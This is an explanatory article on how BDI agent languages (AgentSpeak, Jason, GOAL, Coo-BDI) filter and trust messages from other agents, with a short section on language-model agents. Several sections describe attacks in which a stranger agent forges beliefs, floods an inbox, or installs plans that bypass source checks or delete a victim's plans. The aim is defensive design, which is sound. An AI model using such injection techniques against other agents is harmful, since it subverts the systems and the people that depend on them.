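# Trust and Social-Acceptance Filters on Messages Between Agents

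## What happens when one agent receives a message from another?

A software agent is a program that pursues goals on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps as circumstances change. Several agents that share a job form a multi-agent system. They coordinate mostly by sending one another reports of fact, requests, and sometimes instructions for doing something the receiver could not do before. Each message is an attempt to change how the receiver behaves. Designers of agent languages have worked since the 1990s on how a receiver should treat these attempts, and agents that run on large language models have made the question relevant again.

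Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, describe a team of firefighting robots in a burning building. A robot in a helicopter watches where the fire is spreading and reports to a commander on the ground, who sends the other robots to their posts. The robots on the team all know each other. Suppose a robot from another brigade, which nobody on the team has dealt with before, sends one of the firefighters three messages. The first is a report that fire is spreading towards the south side, the second is a request to move there, and the third is a procedure: whenever fire reaches a stairwell and nobody is on the stairs, open the roof vents and withdraw one floor.

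The firefighter can check the report by turning a camera south. The request concerns one movement and is settled once the robot has moved or stayed put. The procedure applies only when a stairwell is burning, which may not happen until next month, in another building, long after the stranger has gone. Because of these differences, it would be odd for the firefighter to have a single policy of "listening to" the stranger or not. Explaining what it means for a program to use a report, a request or a procedure requires looking at what the program contains.

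### Inside a BDI agent

The classical answer is the BDI agent, short for belief, desire and intention. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention differs from a desire in that the person has committed to it. The software version also has a practical motive, because working out a plan from first principles takes a lot of computing time, often too much for a robot in a fire. Programmers therefore write the plans beforehand, and the agent chooses among them as events unfold.

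AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, reduces this design to a small logic-based language. Its best-known interpreter (the program that runs the agents) is Jason, written in Java. Hubner, one of Jason's developers, dates its first release to January 2004. An AgentSpeak agent has four parts that matter here.

The *belief base* is the set of statements the agent currently holds true, such as "r2 is the commander". Saying that an AgentSpeak agent believes something means only that the statement is in the belief base or follows from what is there. *Events* are additions or removals of beliefs or goals, which may call for a response. Some events come from outside, through sensors or messages, and others arise when a plan the agent is running needs a sub-goal. The *plan library* holds the plans the agent can use. *Intentions* are the plans it is currently carrying out, usually several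 at once.

A plan has a trigger, a context and a body. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, when an agent comes to believe that artist A is playing at venue V, and it likes A, it adopts the goal of booking tickets for A at V. The new belief about the concert is the trigger, the event that the plan responds to. Liking the artist is the context, a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy before the plan applies. The body is the list of steps, and the only step here is to adopt the booking goal. That goal triggers another plan. If the telephone is free, the agent looks up the venue's number, calls it, goes through the booking and chooses seats.

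The interpreter runs in a loop, and each cycle begins by taking one message from the inbox and processing it. The interpreter then picks an event, finds the plans whose trigger matches, keeps those whose context holds, and turns one of them into an intention. Finally, it chooses an intention and executes a single step of it. Processing a message can change the belief base, the event queue or the plan library. It can also prompt an automatic reply or resume an intention that was waiting for an answer. Actions in the world, such as moving a robot's arm, happen only later, through a plan.

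The firefighting example shows the whole sequence. The helicopter robot perceives fire spreading south, and this new belief triggers a plan to tell the ground commander. The commander's interpreter adds the statement to its belief base, records who supplied it, and queues an event. That event triggers a plan to ask the robot nearest the south side to take up position there, even though the commander has not seen any fire. The programmer could have restricted this plan to fires the commander perceives itself, but did not, so a report triggers it just as a sighting would.

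### What a message is meant to do, and what it does

The design of these messages comes from the philosophy of language, particularly the work of J. L. Austin and John Searle, who treated speaking as a kind of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the distinction between content and force with three sentences: "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three have the same content, that the door is shut. They differ in *force*: the speaker asks whether the content is true, orders someone to make it true, or asserts that it is true.

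The force of a message also differs from its effect. Between agents, the sender controls the force and the receiver controls most of the effect. I can urge you to shut the door by saying that I urge you to, but I cannot persuade you by saying that I persuade you, because whether you are persuaded is up to you. Some kinds of force presuppose a relationship between the parties, such as a command, which requires authority, whereas anyone may make a request.

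In ordinary speech, listeners have to guess the force of a sentence such as "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, an order or a threat. Agent languages remove this guesswork by attaching a label, the *performative*, to each message. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) established the practice in the 1990s, and a 2002 standard from the industry body FIPA followed it closely. AgentSpeak messages also follow this practice and have four fields: an identifier, the sender, the performative and the content.

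It proved surprisingly hard to say what the labels mean. An early definition of "tell", by Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin in 1994, required among other things that the sender believe the content. That is a sensible rule for people, but no one can inspect an arbitrary piece of software and establish what it believes, and so no one can establish whether it is using "tell" correctly. Vieira and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining each performative through what the receiver's interpreter does with it. The price is that their definitions hold only for AgentSpeak agents. They cover nine performatives:

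| Performative | What the sender wants | What the receiver's interpreter does if it accepts the message |
|---|---|---|
| tell | the receiver to believe a statement | adds the statement to the belief base, under the sender's name |
| untell | the receiver to stop believing it | removes the sender's backing, and the belief too if no other source supports it |
| achieve | the receiver to pursue a goal | queues the new goal as an event |
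| unachieve | the receiver to drop a goal | queues the dropping of the goal as an event |
| tell-how | the receiver to have a plan | adds the plan to the plan library |
| untell-how | the receiver to disregard a plan | deletes the plan from the plan library |
| ask-if | to know whether the receiver believes a statement | replies with tell or untell |
| ask-all | every belief of the receiver that fits a pattern | replies with all the matches, or with untell if there are none |
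| ask-how | the receiver's plans for some event | replies with tell-how and the plans, if any |

The list in the Jason documentation is nearly the same. It has "askOne" in place of ask-if, and it adds "signal", which queues an event in the receiver without storing a belief.

### Five things that "accepting a message" can mean

When people say that an agent "trusts" or "accepts" a message, they might mean any of five things, and mixing these up causes a lot of confusion.

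One part of handling a message is *authenticating* it, or establishing who sent it. In AgentSpeak, the delivery rule moves a message from one agent's outbox to another's inbox and fills in the sender's name, so no agent can pose as another within the formal model. On a real network, someone has to build that guarantee. Even then, authentication doesn't establish whether the sender is reliable. The firefighter may be certain that the report came from the other brigade's robot and still not know whether that robot is good at locating fires.

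*Admitting* a message means letting the interpreter process it at all. In AgentSpeak, the programmer supplies a yes-or-no test called the social-acceptance function, and the interpreter discards any message that fails it.

When a tell message gets through, its content enters the receiving agent's belief base, and the agent now believes it in the thin sense given above. Acting on that belief is a separate step, and the programmer has to attend to both. In a tutorial from the Jason project, an agent called Alice tells an agent called Bob that Bob is happy, and one of Bob's plans responds by saying hello. The tutorial then restricts the plan to senders whom Bob believes to be sincere. A malicious agent can get around this by first telling Bob that it is sincere and then telling him that he is happy. The tutorial fixes this by having the plan count a belief about sincerity only when Bob himself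 is its source. The malicious agent's claim to be sincere is still in Bob's belief base, but the plan doesn't rely on it.

*Adopting* a request is a further step. An achieve message puts a goal in the receiver's event queue, but the receiver pursues it only if it already has a suitable plan. Vieira and colleagues sketch a more courteous arrangement, in which the receiver has two plans for the same delegated task. If it can take the task on, it tells the requester that it agrees, does the work and reports back when it has finished. Otherwise, it replies that it cannot do the task. The programmer determines how independent the agent is by writing the contexts of these plans.

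Installing a plan works differently. Once the receiver admits a tell-how message, the plan goes straight into its plan library, where it waits for its trigger. The receiver's existing plans have no influence on whether it is added. In Jason, an agent can also request plans with an askHow message. The answer is a list of plans, which the agent can choose whether to add to its library. In the formal rules of Vieira and colleagues, however, the answer to an askHow message installs the plans on arrival.

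These five do not each require the one before. A firefighter can follow its commander's order to move south without any belief about where the fire is. It could admit the stranger's report without being sure who the stranger is, store it as an unconfirmed claim, and look south before acting. It could believe the whole report and still decline the request because the commander wants it on the north side. In any of these cases, it could keep the stairwell procedure out of its plan library.

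### When the agent is a language model

A language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model that reads text and calls tools, need not have any of these parts. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, observe that such a model has no proper equivalent of "tell", because it has no database to update; a fact supplied in the prompt lasts for the current session, and changing what the model has learned takes retraining. Messages from other agents arrive as text in the same context as the agent's own instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google and several universities and companies, describes the result as a single stream of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) that mixes trusted and untrusted material. The order of the text can also matter. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava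 (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and its settings. When they were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63%. A designer can still add the older machinery, though a language-model agent will run without it. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) presents a library that connects language models to an agent programming language called ASTRA and uses the agent's stored beliefs to fill out its prompts.

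## How does a social-acceptance function decide which messages get through?

An AgentSpeak interpreter processes at most one message per cycle, and the social-acceptance function (SocAcc) can stop that message before it has any effect. Vieira and colleagues let the programmer define the function, but they specify when it runs in the cycle, what information it receives, and what the interpreter does after each result.

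### The rules

A message is a tuple ⟨mid, id, ilf, cnt⟩ containing an identifier, the sender, the performative (ilf stands for "illocutionary force") and the content. Every message goes into the receiver's inbox, whoever sent it. At the start of a cycle, the selection function S_M picks one message, and the interpreter evaluates SocAcc(id, ilf, cnt), which returns true or false.

S_M only sets priorities. Vieira and colleagues suggest, for example, that a busy agent should leave questions in the inbox for a while, because answering one can mean searching the whole plan library. A message that S_M passes over stays in the inbox for the next cycle, whereas one that fails SocAcc is discarded.

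The table below gives four of the rules, where m is the selected message. Waiting is the set of suspended intentions, each paired with the identifier of the question it is waiting on. A prime marks the state after the rule has run.

| Rule | Conditions | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | m = ⟨mid, id, Tell, Bs⟩; no intention is waiting on mid; SocAcc(id, Tell, Bs) | Inbox′ = Inbox \ {m}; for each b in Bs, Beliefs′ = Beliefs + b[id] and Events′ = Events ∪ {⟨+b[id], ⊤⟩} |
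| Tell, as a reply | as above, except that (mid, i) ∈ Waiting for some intention i | as above, and Waiting′ = Waiting \ {(mid, i)}; Intentions′ = Intentions ∪ {i} |
| Achieve | m = ⟨mid, id, Achieve, at⟩; SocAcc(id, Achieve, at) | Inbox′ = Inbox \ {m}; Events′ = Events ∪ {⟨+!at, ⊤⟩} |
| NotSocAcc | m = ⟨mid, id, ilf, cnt⟩; ¬SocAcc(id, ilf, cnt) | Inbox′ = Inbox \ {m} |

The first rule adds each statement in the set Bs to the belief base, with the sender's name in square brackets. It also queues an event for each statement, marked ⊤ to show that the event belongs to no intention already under way. If the message answers an earlier question, the interpreter also returns the intention behind that question to the active set. The Achieve rule queues a new goal, marked by the exclamation mark, and does not change the belief base. The NotSocAcc rule covers all nine performatives and only removes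 the message from the inbox.

Two omissions in these rules will cause trouble. SocAcc does not receive the identifier, so it cannot distinguish an answer the agent is waiting for from an unsolicited statement. The Achieve rule drops the sender's name, so a new goal lacks the [id] tag that a new belief carries.

### What the programmer should weigh

For a tell message, Vieira and colleagues suggest checking whether the sender is a relevant source of information. They add that in some cases the receiver shouldn't even remember that the sender believes the statement. For an achieve message, they suggest checking whether the sender has enough power over the receiver or, if not, whether the receiver wants to do the sender a favour.

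They leave the other performatives to the reader, and the risks vary. An untell message from a stranger can do little harm, because it withdraws only the stranger's own backing for a belief. A question is riskier, because the interpreter composes the answer itself as soon as SocAcc returns true. No plan can block the answer, so by admitting the question the agent has agreed to disclose what it believes on the subject. Tell-how and untell-how messages, which add and delete plans, also take effect as soon as SocAcc returns true.

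The idea behind SocAcc is older than AgentSpeak. In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault proposed a theory of speech acts that treated utterances the way planning programs treat actions, with preconditions and effects. Hearers often refuse requests, so a request can't guarantee that the hearer will want to do what is asked. In Cohen and Perrault's theory, the request therefore lets the hearer know what the speaker wants, and a separate step has to cause the hearer to want it too. Vieira and colleagues present SocAcc as the link between a message's force and its effect, the receiver's counterpart to Cohen and Perrault's "cause to want" and "cause to believe" predicates.

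The comparison fits belief better than desire. Once SocAcc admits a tell message, the statement is in the belief base and no further step is needed, whereas an admitted achieve message still needs a suitable plan.

### Four messages to a firefighter

In the firefighting example, r1 is the robot in the helicopter, r2 is the commander on the ground and r3 is one of the firefighters. r2 receives r1's report as ⟨mid1, r1, Tell, {spreading(south)}⟩. The Tell rule adds spreading(south)[r1] to r2's belief base. This produces an event that leads r2 to send r3 the order ⟨mid2, r2, Achieve, fight_post(r3, south)⟩.

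Vieira and colleagues do not write out r3's function and remark only that it would probably follow the firefighters' ranks. They also describe it as having let the order into r3's inbox, which doesn't match their own rules, where delivery is unconditional and the test comes after selection. Here is one function a programmer might write, with a row for r9, a robot from another brigade:

| Sender | tell | achieve | ask-if | tell-how |
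|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2, the commander | true | true | true | true |
| r1, the helicopter | true | false | true | false |
| r9, another brigade | false | false | false | false |

The order from r2 passes. The Achieve rule queues the goal +!fight_post(r3, south), and r3 moves south if it has a suitable plan.

Next, r1 reports that the fire has also turned east. This passes too, and r3's belief base gains spreading(east)[r1].

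Then r1, which can see the whole building, tries to move r3 directly by sending ⟨mid4, r1, Achieve, fight_post(r3, east)⟩. The table entry for this message is false, so NotSocAcc removes it. The firefighter believes what the helicopter tells it about the fire but doesn't take orders from it, which suits a chain of command.

The last message is ⟨mid5, r9, Tell, {blocked(stairwell)}⟩. The social-acceptance function returns false again, so r3 keeps no record that anyone mentioned the stairwell. If the stairwell is blocked, r3 has discarded the most useful of the four messages.

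This table doesn't use the content of the message, although SocAcc receives it. A more careful version could accept r1's reports about the fire but reject its reports about who is in command.

The agent processes one message per cycle, even if it rejects that message. Suppose S_M selects messages in order of arrival, and r9 sends two hundred of them just before r2 sends its order. The firefighter spends two hundred cycles discarding r9's messages before it gets to the order. SocAcc can't prevent this, because it checks only messages that S_M has already selected. The programmer has to change S_M so that it selects r2's messages first.

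### What a refusal leaves behind

Suppose now that r3 needs to know whether the stairwell is clear, and r9 is the only robot near it. One of r3's plans sends r9 a question. SocAcc plays no part in sending, so nothing warns r3 that it won't accept the answer. The rules then run as follows:

1. The interpreter gives the question a new identifier, mid7. It takes the intention that asked, i, out of the active set and stores the pair (mid7, i) in Waiting.
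2. The other robot believes that the stairwell is clear, so its interpreter replies with ⟨mid7, r9, Tell, {clear(stairwell)}⟩.
3. The firefighter's interpreter selects the reply and evaluates SocAcc(r9, Tell, {clear(stairwell)}), which is false. The rule for replies requires true, so NotSocAcc applies instead and removes the message from the inbox.
4. The pair (mid7, i) is still in Waiting.

Only a reply that passes SocAcc can take a pair out of Waiting, and r9 has already sent its one reply, so no rule will ever resume intention i. The firefighter's other intentions continue as usual, and the robot may look from outside as if it is working normally.

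A programmer who reasoned that a stranger's untell is harmless might set that cell to true and leave tell at false. An agent answers with untell when it doesn't believe the statement in question, so the intention would resume if r9 answered "no" but stay suspended if r9 answered "yes".

The refusal can also come from r9. If r9's SocAcc returns false for r3's question, r9's interpreter discards the question and sends nothing. The firefighter still waits, and it can't tell whether r9 refused, crashed or never got the question.

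Vieira and colleagues treat missing replies as faults, which occur, for example, when the other agent has left the system or its machine has gone down. They propose that the infrastructure running the agents should detect an overdue reply, resume the intention and make it fail at once, which triggers whatever recovery plan the programmer has written. This would also end r3's wait, though the mechanism is outside the formal rules. Jason implements it by letting programmers set a deadline for a question. If no answer arrives in time, the plan fails with the error label "ask_failed", which a recovery plan can check for. According to the release notes in Jason (2024), version 1.2 added that label in January 2009, and since October 2013 programmers have also been able to set a deadline for any sub-goal. With a three-second deadline, r3 could stop waiting for r9 and point its camera at the stairwell,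 but without one it would still wait indefinitely.

Senders of requests have the opposite problem, because they do not wait at all. In the delegation plans that Vieira and colleagues sketch, the requesting agent notes that it has delegated the job and then sends the request. If the receiver's SocAcc returns false, the requester still sees that the job needs doing, but its note prevents it from asking again, and its remaining plans all depend on a reply that never comes. None of the plans shown can then get the job done, so delegation depends on the programmer following the paper's advice to make sure that SocAcc accepts such requests.

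To decline a message openly, a receiver has to accept it first so that one of its plans can send the refusal. Silently discarding the message makes more sense when the receiver has no obligation to the sender. A reply would also confirm to a hostile sender that the receiver is reading its messages.

### Finer distinctions than yes or no

SocAcc has two limits. First, the programmer defines it at design time, and in principle it does not change while the agent runs. If it is a table of names and command passes from r2 to r5 in the middle of the fire, r3 keeps obeying r2 and ignoring r5 until someone edits the table. Second, SocAcc can only accept or reject a message. When r9 reported the blocked stairwell, r3 needed to keep the report without relying on it.

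Vieira and colleagues describe SocAcc as only an initial filter and hold that more sophisticated notions of trust belong in the agent's plans. Plans can apply these notions because every belief is stored with its sources. A condition in a plan can name one or more sources, and it matches a stored belief only if that belief's sources include all of them. For example, a rescue plan can use the condition drowning(Person)[percept] to require that the agent itself has seen the person drowning, and a plan that acts on an accusation can require two witnesses as sources.

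For the firefighter, this means setting r9's tell cell to true and putting the trust checks in the plans instead. A plan that sends r3 to look at a stairwell could rely on r9's message alone, while a plan that abandons the stairwell and reroutes the team could require blocked(S)[percept]. The same belief would then justify checking the stairwell but not abandoning it, a distinction that no setting of the table can express.

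This is a good answer for beliefs, but the programmer has to remember to check the source in every plan where it matters. A condition that mentions no source matches a belief from any source, since the empty set is a subset of every set, so one forgotten check is enough to let r9 steer the robot. Two names on a belief also don't guarantee that two agents observed it. If r1 repeats what it heard from r9, the belief lists both as sources, and the formal version has no way to record that r1 got the belief from r9.

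The answer is weaker for other kinds of message. Because the Achieve rule drops the sender's name, a plan in the formal version cannot check who set a goal. In the delegation plans, the requester writes its own name into the goal, which works as long as requesters are honest. Jason solves the problem by attaching a source to goals as well as beliefs. For questions and for messages that add or delete plans, Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on SocAcc alone. Jason does record who supplied a plan, and an agent can consider that when choosing which plan to use, but by then the plan is already in the library. A programmer can therefore be lenient in the tell column if the plans check the source of each belief, but should be strictest in the columns where SocAcc is the only check.

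### What Jason does by default

*Jason*, the interpreter's manual (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), gives the default version of the function as a single statement that returns true, under the comment "docile and benevolent agent". Unless the programmer changes this function, a Jason agent accepts every message from any sender, including those containing goals and plans.

To change this, the programmer writes a Java class that extends Jason's Agent class and overrides its socAcc method. The programmer then adds the keyword "agentClass", followed by the class's name, to the agent's entry in the project's configuration file. Jason's current documentation, *Class Agent*, still lists socAcc among the class's public methods. Williams, in *The Jason Interpreter*, a lecture at the University of Liverpool, describes it as "a sort of spam filter" that users typically customise. Unlike most spam filters,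 it does not keep rejected messages in a folder where the owner can look for them.

An auction example in the manual shows the risk to a docile agent. Three agents bid in a series of auctions, and one of them, ag2, normally bids 4. Its ally, ag3, can propose an alliance by telling ag2 that one exists. When the belief arrives, ag2 checks that the agent named in the alliance is its ally, sends ag3 its usual bid, confirms the alliance, and bids 0 from then on so that ag3 can bid for them both. But ag2 never checks who sent the message. With the default socAcc, any agent in the system can tell ag2 that it is allied with ag3, and ag2 will start bidding 0. A socAcc method that accepted statements about this alliance only from ag3 would prevent this, as would a source check in the plan.

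Jason's method can also use more information than the formal function. It receives the whole message, so it can recognise a reply, and its class also has a method called "believes", which looks things up in the belief base. The firefighter's socAcc could therefore check whether the sender is currently the commander. Because the result would depend on r3's beliefs, the code wouldn't have to change when command passes from r2 to r5. But this check would also allow the trick that the malicious agent played on Bob in the Jason tutorial. If r3 accepts statements about who is in command, an impostor can first claim to be the commander and then give orders. To prevent this, the lookup has to count only beliefs from a source that the impostor can't write to, such as r3's own perception.

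A socAcc method that lists the performatives to refuse and returns true for everything else will also accept any performative added later. Jason added the signal performative in May 2019, for example, and such a method would have started admitting signals as soon as someone upgraded the interpreter. Listing the performatives to accept avoids this problem.

### A different default in GOAL

GOAL, an agent language that Koen Hindriks and colleagues developed, handles the same problem without such a filter. A GOAL agent keeps a model of what each other agent believes and wants, and an incoming message changes only the receiver's model of the sender. If r9 told a GOAL firefighter that the stairwell was blocked, the firefighter would record that r9 believes this, but its own beliefs would not change. It would likewise record an order from the commander as something the commander wants. The programmer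 writes separate rules for when the agent should adopt a belief or goal from one of these models.

For beliefs, GOAL differs less from AgentSpeak than it seems to, because blocked(stairwell)[r9] also records what r9 claimed. The languages differ in what happens when the programmer forgets something. An AgentSpeak plan without a source check acts on r9's claim, while a GOAL agent without a rule for adopting such claims does nothing with it. The GOAL agent also still has the claim if r9 later proves reliable, whereas r3 does not once SocAcc has returned false. GOAL requires more work for teams like r1, r2 and r3, whose members already trust one another, because the programmer has to write adoption rules before a report from the helicopter can change what the commander believes.

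## Why is accepting a plan riskier than accepting a belief?

A belief from another agent can only trigger behaviour that the receiver already has. When a tell message passes the social-acceptance function (SocAcc), the interpreter stores the statement and queues an event. If no plan has a matching trigger, the interpreter discards the event and the agent carries on as before. A requested goal works the same way. Even if SocAcc accepts messages it should reject, the programmer who wrote the receiver's plans still decides what those messages can lead to.

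A tell-how message changes those plans, and SocAcc is the only check on it. SocAcc is also the only check on a question, but an admitted question reduces the agent's privacy somewhat without changing its behaviour. An admitted plan affects how the agent responds to later messages, including those from senders unconnected to the plan. Vieira and colleagues hold that an agent's autonomy depends on its plan library, in which they include plans obtained from other agents. Anyone who can add to the library can therefore reduce the agent's autonomy.

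False beliefs can still do harm. In the auction example from Jason's manual, one false statement about an alliance makes ag2 bid 0. But the liar could only switch ag2 to a bid that ag2's programmer had already written, whereas a tell-how message would have let the liar write the bid too.

### The rules for adding and deleting plans

The notation is the same as for the earlier rules. PLs is the set of plans in the message, and Plans is the receiver's plan library.

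| Rule | Conditions | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| TellHow | m = ⟨mid, id, TellHow, PLs⟩; no intention is waiting on mid; SocAcc(id, TellHow, PLs) | Inbox′ = Inbox \ {m}; Plans′ = Plans ∪ PLs |
| TellHow, as a reply | as above, except that (mid, i) ∈ Waiting for some intention i | as above, and Waiting′ = Waiting \ {(mid, i)}; Intentions′ = Intentions ∪ {i} |
| UntellHow | m = ⟨mid, id, UntellHow, PLs⟩; SocAcc(id, UntellHow, PLs) | Inbox′ = Inbox \ {m}; Plans′ = Plans \ PLs |

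The Tell rule attaches the sender's name to each belief and queues an event, so a programmer can write a plan that reacts to the new belief, for instance by checking it. The rules for accepting plans do neither. Because the arrival of a plan triggers nothing, a firefighter agent's programmer can't write a plan that consults the commander whenever a stranger supplies a procedure.

An untell-how message removes a plan from r3's library no matter who put it there, even if r3's programmer wrote it. By contrast, if r3 has seen the fire itself, it keeps believing in the fire whatever r9 retracts.

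To delete one of r3's plans, r9 has to send that exact plan, but it can get a copy with an ask-how message. The reply contains every plan whose trigger matches, whether or not the plan's context currently holds. If r3 accepts both ask-how and deletion messages from r9, r9 can request r3's plans for retreating from a burning stairwell and send them back for deletion.

Jason's library reference describes a narrower kind of removal, in which the action identifies each plan by label and source. Removing Bob's plan l1 therefore leaves the agent's own plan l1 in place.

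### A stranger's plan and a commander's order

Suppose r3 has one plan for taking up a post, and r9 sends it another. In AgentSpeak, the trigger comes before the colon, the context after it, and the body after the arrow:

```
r3's own plan:  +!fight_post(r3, D) : clear_route(D) <- move(D); spray(D).
r9's plan:      +!fight_post(R, D)  : true           <- leave_hose; move(D); spray(D).
```

The stranger means no harm. In its brigade, robots leave their hoses at the door because every post has its own, and the commander checks the route before giving the order. In r3's brigade, not every post has its own hose, and the commander doesn't check the route first.

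1. The message ⟨mid8, r9, TellHow, {r9's plan}⟩ reaches r3, whose SocAcc function is Jason's default and returns true. The interpreter adds the plan to the library. Nothing else happens.
2. A month later, r2 orders r3 to the south side with an achieve message. SocAcc returns true, as it should, and the interpreter queues the event +!fight_post(r3, south).
3. The interpreter selects this event and collects the relevant plans, meaning those with a matching trigger. Both plans qualify.
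4. It then checks their contexts. The south corridor is blocked, so r3 has no belief clear_route(south) and its own plan drops out. The context of r9's plan is always true.
5. The selection function S_Ap chooses among the applicable plans. Only r9's plan is left, so it becomes an intention.
6. Over the next few cycles, r3 puts down its hose and sets off along a blocked corridor.

SocAcc ran twice, and its second result was clearly correct. No rule compares the order with the plan r3 will use to carry it out.

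Without r9's plan, r3 would have had no applicable plan at step 4. The order would have failed, and r3 would have stayed where it was, perhaps using a recovery plan to tell r2 why. AgentSpeak agents often decline tasks because none of their plans applies. The programmer put clear_route(D) in the context to keep r3 out of blocked corridors, and r9's plan removed that protection without changing the plan that contained it.

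The new plan could also have stayed idle, since it does nothing until a matching event occurs. If its context had used a predicate from the other brigade's vocabulary, such as route_ok(D), the plan would never have applied, because r3 would never have held that belief. And if the south corridor had been clear, both plans would have applied and S_Ap would have had to choose. In Jason, a new plan can go in front of the existing ones or behind them. Hubner, publishing as jomifred (2008), introduced this option and made "behind" the default. If S_Ap takes the first applicable plan in the library, r9's plan then runs only when r3's own plan doesn't apply. This is still risky, because the borrowed plan takes over in exactly the situations where the programmer wanted r3 to hold back.

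### Acting with the receiver's powers

Once a plan is running, the interpreter treats it like any other. Its actions go to r3's motors and tools, so r9's plan can unlock fire doors if r3 can. If the plan sends a message, the delivery rule names r3 as the sender, so the commander accepts a report it would discard if it came from r9.

A plan can also add beliefs. When a plan's body contains an instruction such as +sincere(r9), the interpreter stores the belief with the source annotation "self", which marks it as the agent's own. The Jason tutorial keeps Bob from being fooled by having him count a belief about sincerity only if he is its source. A stranger who can get one plan into Bob's library can defeat this fix by making Bob the source. Requiring the source "percept" instead would be safer, because in the formal rules a plan's body can't write that annotation.

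Plans from outside can also skip source checks. Suppose r3's own plan for abandoning a stairwell requires blocked(S)[percept], meaning r3 must see the obstruction itself. A stranger's plan could have the trigger +blocked(S) with no condition on the source. If r3 accepts that plan, a tell message from r9 is enough to make it leave. Accepting beliefs leniently and checking their sources in the plans worked well in the previous section, but that approach relies on a careful programmer having written all the plans.

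The delay makes such faults hard to trace. An investigator who reads the logs of the fire finds a proper order from r2, followed by a robot walking into a blocked corridor without its hose. The message from r9 is a month old, and in the formal version the library has no record of it. Jensen and Villadsen note in *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* that inconsistent beliefs sometimes result from incorrect plans, so the evidence may even point to the wrong component.

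### Can an accepted plan change the filter?

Jason handles messages with plans, so a plan received from another agent might be able to change the filter that admitted it. A code change that Hubner made in March 2009 includes the default plan for answering ask-how messages. Its trigger is a goal named kqml_received, which takes the sender, performative, content and identifier as arguments. The plan collects the relevant plans and sends them back. Programmers can write their own plans with this trigger. In one of the demonstration programs that jomifred updated, an agent uses such a plan to accept a new performative, tellRule, which supplies rules for deriving beliefs.

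An accepted plan can indirectly change what SocAcc accepts. If a programmer has written a socAcc method that looks up the current commander in the belief base and trusts beliefs whose source is "self", a plan from outside can add such a belief and so change what the method returns. The plan doesn't rewrite SocAcc itself, which is a Java method. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool also place the filter before message handling, so messages that SocAcc rejects never reach the agent's plans.

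Jason handles a message less securely once it has passed the filter. Its plan library accepts plans triggered by kqml_received. The code, which Hubner revised in April 2015, sets a flag when such a plan comes from outside the default file. The order of the plans gives some protection, because Jason loads its default handlers after the programmer's own plans, so that the programmer's versions come first, and puts any plan that arrives later behind the defaults. If the agent picks the first applicable plan, a handler from another agent normally has no effect on a performative that Jason already covers.

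A plan's body can contain Jason's action for removing plans. If no source is named, that action removes plans whose source is "self", the annotation given to plans added to the library without a source. An accepted plan could therefore delete a default handler by its label and leave a stranger's handler to process, for example, all incoming questions. The source check on removal would not prevent this, because the agent itself is removing the plan.

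### Why accept plans at all?

Given these risks, a programmer might set the whole tell-how column to false. But then the agent can't do anything its programmer didn't foresee. If r2 orders r3 to shut off a gas main and r3 has no plan for that, the order fails, even if the job is urgent and many robots nearby know how to do it. r3 could ask one of them to do it, but only if that robot can reach the main.

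As a small example of the benefit, Vieira and colleagues write three plans that let two agents reach a shared belief, meaning that each believes a statement and believes that the other does too. An agent without these plans can still take part if it accepts them in a tell-how message.

Other researchers made this kind of learning a routine part of how agents work. *1000 Years of Coo-BDI* (Mascardi and Ancona, 2012) recounts how, at a 2003 workshop, two groups independently proposed ways for BDI agents to cooperate. One group presented an early version of the message rules above, and the other presented Coo-BDI (short for cooperative BDI), in which an agent that needs a plan asks agents it trusts. The two groups combined their work the following year. *Coo-AgentSpeak* (Ancona and Mascardi, 2004) describes the result, which runs on Jason, and discusses using it for multimedia museum guides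 on visitors' handheld devices.

A later extension, CooL-AgentSpeak, lets agents exchange plans even when they use different words for the same thing. In *CooL-AgentSpeak*, Mascardi, Ancona and colleagues imagine an inexperienced digital butler that has no plan for invitees when it learns that its owner has invited John, while a more experienced butler has an excellent plan for guests. The developers also proposed the language for municipal registry offices, which follow the same regulations on identity cards but differ in small details of procedure.

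### Rules for borrowing plans

In Coo-BDI, the receiver starts the exchange. When an event occurs, the agent decides whether to look for plans elsewhere, and from whom. A stranger can't use this mechanism to send r3 a plan for something that r3 isn't dealing with. Each agent has a cooperation strategy with four settings, all of which can change while it runs:

| Setting | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
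| trusted agents | a list of names | which agents to ask |
| retrieval policy | always | ask others at every event |
| | noLocal | ask only if the agent has no relevant plan of its own |
| acquisition policy | discard | use the borrowed plan, then drop it |
| | add | keep it alongside the agent's own plans |
| | replace | put it in place of the agent's own relevant plans |
| timeout | milliseconds | how long to wait for answers |

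Each plan also has an access specifier that controls who may receive it. A private plan stays with its owner, a public plan is available to anyone, and "only" restricts a plan to named agents. These specifiers protect the agent that supplies plans. They would stop r9 from reading r3's retreat procedure with an ask-how message, but they don't protect r3 from a bad plan.

To compare the acquisition policies, suppose r3's retrieval policy is "always" and r3 trusts only r4, a robot from another squad. When r2 orders r3 to a post, r3 asks r4 for help and receives the plan that leaves the hose at the door. After that, r3 stops trusting r4. Later, r2 gives a second order, and this time the route is blocked.

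| Acquisition policy | First order, clear route | Library afterwards | Second order, blocked route |
|---|---|---|---|
| discard | either plan may run | r3's own plan | r3 stays where it is |
| add | either plan may run | both plans | r4's plan runs |
| replace | r4's plan runs | r4's plan | r4's plan runs |

None of the policies protects r3 during the first order, and losing the hose once may be enough to lose the building. "Discard" limits the damage to that one event. Under "add" and "replace", removing r4 from the list of trusted agents comes too late, because the list applies only to new requests, not to plans r3 already has. "Replace" is the worst of the three because it also deletes r3's own plan, so even if someone later finds and removes the borrowed plan, r3 can no longer take up a post.

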